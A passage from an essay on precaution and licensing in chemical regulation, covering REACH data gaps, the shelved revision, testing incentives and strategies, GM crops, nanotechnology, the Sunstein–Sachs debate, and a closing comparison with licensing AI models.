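A compliance check mainly establishes whether a registration contains the required information. Rudén's research group looked at how companies had judged the studies they submitted. In *Reliability and relevance evaluations of REACH data* (2019), Ingre-Khans, Ågerstrand, Beronius and Rudén examined the public registration data for 60 substances, focusing on repeated-dose toxicity studies. They found that the system for evaluating studies was neither systematic nor transparent.

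Companies mostly called a study reliable because it followed an official test guideline and "good laboratory practice", a set of rules for how laboratories plan, record and archive their work. Those rules make it harder to invent or lose results, but they do not guarantee that a study could detect the harm in question. University researchers seldom work under them, so a company that relies on this criterion will tend to trust industry's own tests and discount academic studies. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues criticised regulators for the same pattern.

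The reasons companies gave were often vague or confusing. Some dismissed a study as unreliable because its published description was incomplete, although a badly described experiment may have been sound. The system also had companies rate a study's reliability without properly covering its relevance to the question. Outsiders therefore could not always tell why a company had set a worrying result aside.

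This matters more under REACH than it did before, because the company now makes the first assessment of its own product. The agency has some ways to check the underlying work. In 2025, for instance, it requested 12 study audits, 11 chosen at random and one because of a specific concern. An audit can show whether a laboratory followed the rules, but the company's interpretation of the results has to be checked separately.

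### How the data requirements have changed

The Commission can amend the annexes to REACH without passing a new law, and it has changed several of the requirements that Rudén and Hansson analysed. In 2015, it replaced the two-generation study with an extended one-generation study, which uses fewer animals and can also include tests for effects on the developing brain and immune system. In 2016, it made tests on cells or tissue the normal way to assess skin and eye irritation. Rudén and Hansson had noted that REACH already called for such tests in 2009, when no internationally standardised versions existed.

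Since 2020, companies have also had to provide specific data on nanoforms, which are versions of a substance made of extremely small particles. CIRS Group reports a severe lack of toxicological data and says that most companies registering nanoforms have not met their obligations.

None of these amendments introduced a toxicity test for the older, low-volume substances without priority. The mismatch between the two sets of rules has reappeared elsewhere. In 2023, the EU added new hazard classes to its classification rules, including one for endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones, and one for substances that persist and travel easily through water. The EU has not yet updated the registration requirements to match, and the Council note lists this among the steps the Commission could still take.

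### The stalled revision

In October 2020, the Commission announced a full revision of REACH to improve the dossiers, identify dangerous substances better, and simplify authorisation and restriction. After several delays, the Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version of the proposal on 26 September 2025. Member states pressed the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, for news in October 2025, but she had no timetable to offer, according to Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*.

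On 27 April 2026, Roswall told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal. "Now is not the time to revise REACH," she said, according to the trade news site ChemRadar. Instead, the Commission would improve enforcement and simplify the annexes through a committee procedure that involves member states but bypasses the Parliament. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), attributed the decision to growing pressure from political parties and member states, notably Germany.

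The European chemical industry association Cefic and its German counterpart VCI supported the decision, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026). Their main concern is competitiveness. The Council note describes an industry facing high energy and raw material costs and competition from foreign firms, some of which ignore EU rules. Companies say they need stable rules before they can commit to investments, and a new law could take years to negotiate.

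More data would also require more animal tests. A standard 28-day study uses at least 40 animals, with ten in each of three dosed groups and ten in an undosed group. Extending the requirement to 1,000 more substances would take about 40,000 animals, usually rats. Groups as small as those in the invented solvent's study would give less certainty than one might hope.

Some warnings about animal testing have been too pessimistic. In a 2009 commentary in *Nature*, the toxicologists Thomas Hartung and Costanza Rovida estimated that REACH could require 54 million animals and cost €9.5 billion over ten years. They assumed at least 68,000 substances, about three times as many as companies had registered by 2018. Still, their concern about unnecessary tests was reasonable, and Rudén and Hansson also wanted to use fewer animals.

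Civil society groups opposed the decision to drop the revision. One of them, Corporate Europe Observatory, complained that members of the Commission had met industry 93 times and civil society only 14 times. By that count, industry had much better access, though the count doesn't measure how far the meetings influenced the outcome. Table.Media's *Chemicals* (2026) mentions experts who feared "serious consequences for human health and the environment".

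People encounter many chemicals at once, and doses that are each within their own limit can be harmful together. One proposed change to REACH would have added an extra safety factor for such combined exposure, according to European Outdoor Group's *REACH revision not to be continued*. A group of chemists proposed a similar factor in *Science* in 2026. That August, The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) noted that no major changes to REACH were expected soon.

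Industry's argument for stable rules is strongest against new obligations whose costs nobody can yet predict, and much weaker as a reason to tolerate incomplete dossiers, since companies have known the basic requirements for almost two decades. Better enforcement would also help the companies that comply, because they currently compete with importers who skip registration.

In November 2026, EU ministers approved a separate package that simplifies chemical labelling and postpones some revised classification and labelling rules from 2028 to 2030 (The Brussels Times, *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*, 2026). The Commission had estimated that its proposals would save industry at least €363 million a year, according to the National Law Review.

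Without a new law, companies are unlikely to have to register polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics. But the law firm Squire Patton Boggs thinks that the Commission could still use the committee procedure to demand more data on substances in the low tonnage bands, where Rudén and Hansson found the widest gaps in 2009.

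## What would licensing of other technologies need?

Licensing goes further than REACH registration because a company may not sell a product until an authority has approved it. Many governments already license drugs, pesticides and nuclear power plants. A licensing law can still fail if companies gain by staying ignorant about their products' risks or if testing money goes to the wrong products. Hansson and Rudén's proposals for chemicals address both problems.

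Weill (2005), who edited *European Proposal for Chemicals Regulation*, the proceedings of a Paris workshop on REACH, thought that reversing the burden of proof works mainly as an incentive, since producers can seldom prove their case outright. Its effect depends on what they do when they expect to lose without evidence.

### Making ignorance costly

The EU's classification rules discouraged companies from testing their products, according to Hansson and Rudén (2003) in *Improving the incentives for toxicity testing*. They analysed the logic of the rules and recent changes in how individual substances were classified.

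They suggested two remedies. One was to write "negative clauses" into the rules, so that new information could also make a classification less strict. If the invented solvent carried a warning because of its ambiguous ten-rat study, a clause might remove the warning once a much larger study had found no liver damage. The other remedy was a new danger class, marked with a question mark, for substances with a serious lack of data. An untested solvent would then carry a warning that its seller could remove only by testing it.

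A question mark warns the buyer, but a regulator still has to decide how strictly to treat the substance. In *A risk‐neutral default for chemical risk management*, Hansson and Rudén (2008) proposed treating it as if it had the average toxicity of the tested substances in its group. They developed this approach only for acute toxicity, the harm from a single or brief exposure, but thought it could extend to other kinds of harm.

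The reasoning comes from standard decision theory. If all you know about a substance is which group it belongs to, the group's average is a better estimate of its toxicity than zero. Zero would be a particularly bad estimate for industrial chemicals. Of the substances that entered the EU market after 1981 and had to undergo detailed testing, about 70% were found to be hazardous enough to need a label.

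Suppose ten tested solvents average 4 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 10, and an untested solvent is assigned that average. A company that expects its solvent to score 1 has a reason to test it, but a company that expects a 7 does not. A pessimistic default of 9, which is closer to the approach in *Precautionary defaults*, would give both companies a reason to test. However, even a harmless solvent would count as a 9 until its maker paid for the study.

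The average has a further weakness if testing is voluntary. If ten more companies test solvents that score 1, the average of the tested group falls from 4 to 2.5. The solvent that would have scored 7 now counts as a 2.5, although it has not changed. Regulators could avoid this by calculating the average from a random sample, but somebody would have to pay for the testing.

The American legal scholar Noah Sachs argues in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) that the threat of lawsuits more likely discourages companies from testing their chemicals than encourages them to do it. In an American civil suit, the victim has to prove that the chemical caused the harm and can demand to see the company's own research, but a company that has done no research has none to hand over.

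### Choosing what to test

Even with incentives to test, someone must decide which tests to do. In "Towards more efficient testing strategies" (2008), Nordberg, Rudén and Hansson assume that testing should identify as many chemicals of concern as possible with limited resources. Hansson and Rudén had already written about the problem in "Priority-Setting in the REACH System" (2006) and "Towards a Theory of Tiered Testing" (2007).

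The National Academies' *Toxicity Testing for Assessment of Environmental Agents* (2006) distinguishes three basic strategies: a battery (a specific set of tests), a tiered sequence like the one REACH uses for damage to genes, and a tailored approach. EFSA's definition of *tiered approach* adds an even cheaper first step, using existing information.

An invented example illustrates the savings and drawbacks of tiered testing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 untested substances are seriously hazardous. An animal study costs €100,000 and, on a generous assumption, is never wrong. A screening test on cells costs €2,000, catches 80% of the hazardous substances, and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Interpreting the same screening test more cautiously catches 95% of the hazardous substances but wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones.

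| Strategy | Cost (€ million) | Hazardous substances found | Hazardous substances missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal study of all 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Animal study of 190 chosen at random | 19 | 19 | 81 |
| Screening, then animal study of those flagged | 19 | 80 | 20 |
| Cautious screening, then animal study of those flagged | 38.5 | 95 | 5 |

For €19 million, screening substances before doing animal studies finds more than four times as many hazardous ones as doing animal studies on substances chosen at random. Interpreting the screening results more cautiously finds another 15, at €1.3 million each. Finding the last five would cost over €12 million each, because every substance would need animal studies. Whether that is worth the money depends on how many people are exposed to those substances and how badly they would be harmed.

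The main danger in this approach, as in REACH's tests for damage to genes, comes from the 20 substances that the ordinary screening misses. A licensing authority could reduce this danger by treating a clean screening result as weaker evidence than a clean animal study, and by fully testing a few of the unflagged substances to estimate how many the screening misses.

*A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* models a testing programme with a fixed yearly budget, so cheaper tests also allow more chemicals to enter testing each year. The model counts data as available only when a test is finished, so a slow but excellent study leaves regulators without an answer for longer.

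Someone also has to decide which substances go first. Weill points out that regulators often lack the data to rank them by risk, and she thinks it more realistic to combine hazard with the quantity produced. She also credits Hansson with the idea of making more use of physical and chemical properties that laboratories can measure before a substance is sold. *Precautionary defaults* recommends similar research, including on the links between a chemical's persistence and its effects, and on monitoring contaminants in breast milk and polar regions. Finding a substance in the Arctic shows that it lasts and travels, even if its effects are still unknown.

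Applegate (2009), another American legal scholar, favours precaution but would have regulators rely mainly on existing information and demand less new data. This would be quicker, and it would avoid studying a chemical for decades without acting. But it works best for chemicals that somebody has already studied. Regulators would still need a default for the thousands of unstudied chemicals, and a good default needs test data from similar substances.

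### Safer alternatives and the six reforms

A ban does little good if companies switch to something worse. In 2011, Hansson and Rudén published an article with Linda Molander on "the substitution principle", the idea that users should replace a dangerous substance when a less dangerous alternative would work. In their REACH commentary, Rudén and Hansson had called for replacing high-risk substances with less risky ones as far as possible.

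Replacing a hazardous chemical with a safer one requires data about both. In 2008, the US Congress banned several phthalates, which soften plastic and can interfere with hormones, from toys and other children's products. Sachs admits that toy makers might have switched to a more hazardous chemical. He proposes requiring basic tests of a wide range of chemicals, so that regulators can compare a phthalate with its potential replacement. Under REACH, applicants for authorisation already do part of this comparison.

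Substitution was one of six reforms that Rudén and Hansson proposed in 2009:

1. Settle which low-volume substances companies must test, and when they may skip a test.
2. Apply roughly the requirements for ten tonnes a year to substances made in quantities of one to ten tonnes, and look for ways to cover some substances below one tonne.
3. Develop tests that take account of limited budgets and reduce the use of animals.
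4. Identify the most dangerous substances efficiently and promote safer replacements.
5. Report missing data systematically, on labels and in the safety data sheets that professional users receive, and take it into account in decisions.
6. Control chemicals in finished goods as well as those sold as chemicals. People encounter brominated flame retardants, for example, through electronics, furniture and building materials.

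### Genetically modified crops

Hansson has also applied his view of precaution to a technology that its opponents often want to restrict on precautionary grounds. In *How to be Cautious but Open to Learning* (2016), he argues that precaution requires credible, though not conclusive, scientific evidence of a possible danger. He also argues that, as science advances, decision-makers should tighten the rules if the danger proves greater than they suspected, and relax or lift them if it proves smaller. A summary from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences (SLU), *Precautionary measures in need of an update* (2017), adds that guesses without scientific support are not enough.

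Hansson thinks most laws on agricultural biotechnology fail this test because legislators have not kept them up to date. Geneticists, plant biologists and ecologists can now identify potentially problematic breeding projects much better than the old legal criteria can. He wants precaution directed at those projects, and wants any law based on current science to include a procedure for revising the law.

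The EU has moved slowly in this direction. In 2018, its highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the same rules as older genetically modified ones, so they need approval before anyone may grow or sell them. In 2023, the Commission proposed exempting plants from most of these rules if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on the proposal in December 2025.

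Hansson asks for evidence of danger before restricting a crop, but he would put a warning on a chemical merely because nobody has tested it. These positions are consistent if the record of similar products counts as evidence. When most new industrial chemicals turn out to need a hazard label, that is a credible reason to be wary of the next one. A new crop variety deserves the same wariness only if similar varieties have caused trouble or something specific about it gives cause for concern. The altered earthworm that Hansson would not release gives such cause, because nobody could recapture it.

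### When almost nothing is known

Some technologies are too new to have a record. In the early 2000s, critics of nanotechnology, which manipulates matter on a scale of billionths of a metre, warned of mind control and self-replicating machines, while enthusiasts promised cheap solar energy and the end of major diseases. Hansson (2004), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, observes that risk analysis was little help. Such analysis estimates the probabilities of known dangers, and nobody knew whether most of these devices were feasible.

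Both camps relied on what Hansson calls "mere possibility arguments", that we should stop the technology because it could lead to something terrible, or develop it because it could lead to something wonderful. Such arguments are sometimes reasonable, but anyone can invent an unlimited number of them, so he proposes two tests for rejecting the bad ones.

The test of alternative effects is whether an opposite effect of the same technology is just as plausible and at least as important. Brain implants might let someone control a person's behaviour, but they might also help disabled people move again. The test of alternative causes is whether the outcome is just as plausible without the technology. Critics feared a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology, but almost any useful invention could create such a divide. The same test counts against enthusiasts who promised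 cheap desalination through nanotechnology, since biotechnology might achieve it first.

These tests remove weak arguments but don't show how to weigh strong ones, and Hansson calls them only a first beginning. They don't resolve his own example of insect-sized flying robots, which could be used for attacks but might also prevent wars by giving each side reliable intelligence about the other. For licensing, the tests suggest that an imaginable disaster is not enough to refuse an application. The applicant should have to answer a danger that is specific to the product and not offset by an equally plausible benefit.

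Laboratories can, however, test nanomaterials that are already on sale. Legal Planet's *Getting serious about toxicity testing* (2009) describes a fear that the cost of testing would discourage innovation, especially in the small firms where many nanomaterials originate. It presents innovation as a legitimate goal but calls the reluctance to test troubling. The cost to small firms is a good reason to use tiered testing or to share the expense, but not to assume that their products are safe.

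### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that strong precaution cannot guide anyone, because every option carries some risk and so it forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Long drug trials, for example, keep dangerous medicines off the market, but patients may die waiting for good ones. Banning genetically modified crops might protect ecosystems but increase hunger. Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of these risks and overlook others. He accepts weaker versions, which say only that regulators need not wait for decisive evidence, and he would have regulators compare all the costs and benefits.

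Sachs replies that Sunstein criticizes an extreme rule, one that requires regulation of any possible risk, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Sachs defends a narrower rule, under which a product that poses a serious threat is regulated by default, and whoever wants to sell it has to show that the risk is acceptable. The legislature decides what counts as acceptable, and could even ask the company to show that the benefits exceed the costs.

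The default could also be a warning or a limit on certain uses rather than a ban. Sachs cites Hansson's 1997 article on this point. Hansson wanted precautions for both known carcinogens and chemicals whose effects nobody can determine accurately, but with "different degrees of stringency".

Sachs's best evidence comes from existing laws. American companies must show that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it, and the country's drug industry is still highly innovative. Regulators created faster approval routes for important drugs to reduce the delay that Sunstein worries about. The global ban on the pesticide DDT makes an exception for countries that register to use it against malaria mosquitoes.

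These cases show that licensing need not paralyse anyone, but not that the authorities struck the right balance, since the drug industry can be profitable even if many patients died waiting for drugs to be approved. The negotiators arrived at the DDT exception by weighing one danger against another, much as Sunstein recommends.

Leaving the burden of proof with the authority can also cause paralysis. Under the US chemicals law of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove an "unreasonable risk" and choose the least burdensome way to deal with it. By the time Sachs wrote, the agency had ordered tests of only about 200 of 84,000 chemicals, and a court had overturned its ban on asbestos. Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016.

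Sachs wants licences only for some risks. Natural disasters and old waste sites have no producer who could carry the burden of proof, and a licensing authority needs expensive experts to review applications. He thinks lawsuits and insurance deal well enough with chainsaws and skydiving, where people know they are taking a risk. Licensing makes more sense when people do not consent to the risk, when the company could not pay for the damage, or when later regulation would come too late.

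### AI models

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Such an agency would face the same detection problem as a toxicologist. If testers try 300 times to get dangerous instructions from a model and always fail, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, only that fewer than about 1% of similar attempts would succeed. A million attempts could still produce 10,000 successes. Real attackers may also do better than the testers, because they can keep changing their approach until something works.

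Other parts of the comparison with chemicals are weaker. Toxicologists can order a 28-day study under an international guideline, and laboratories in different countries will run it in much the same way. AI developers and regulators have no agreed tests to settle whether a model is safe enough. A solvent also stays the same after approval, whereas developers update their models and customers connect them to new tools, so a licence would have to specify which changes need new approval.

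Choosing a default would also be harder, because an average based on earlier models could badly underestimate a new model that can do things they could not.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly does not require licensing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, notify the Commission and report serious incidents, but they do not need the Commission's approval before release. This is closer to REACH registration than to authorisation. The Act does require an outside check before sale for some other systems, such as AI in certain medical devices.
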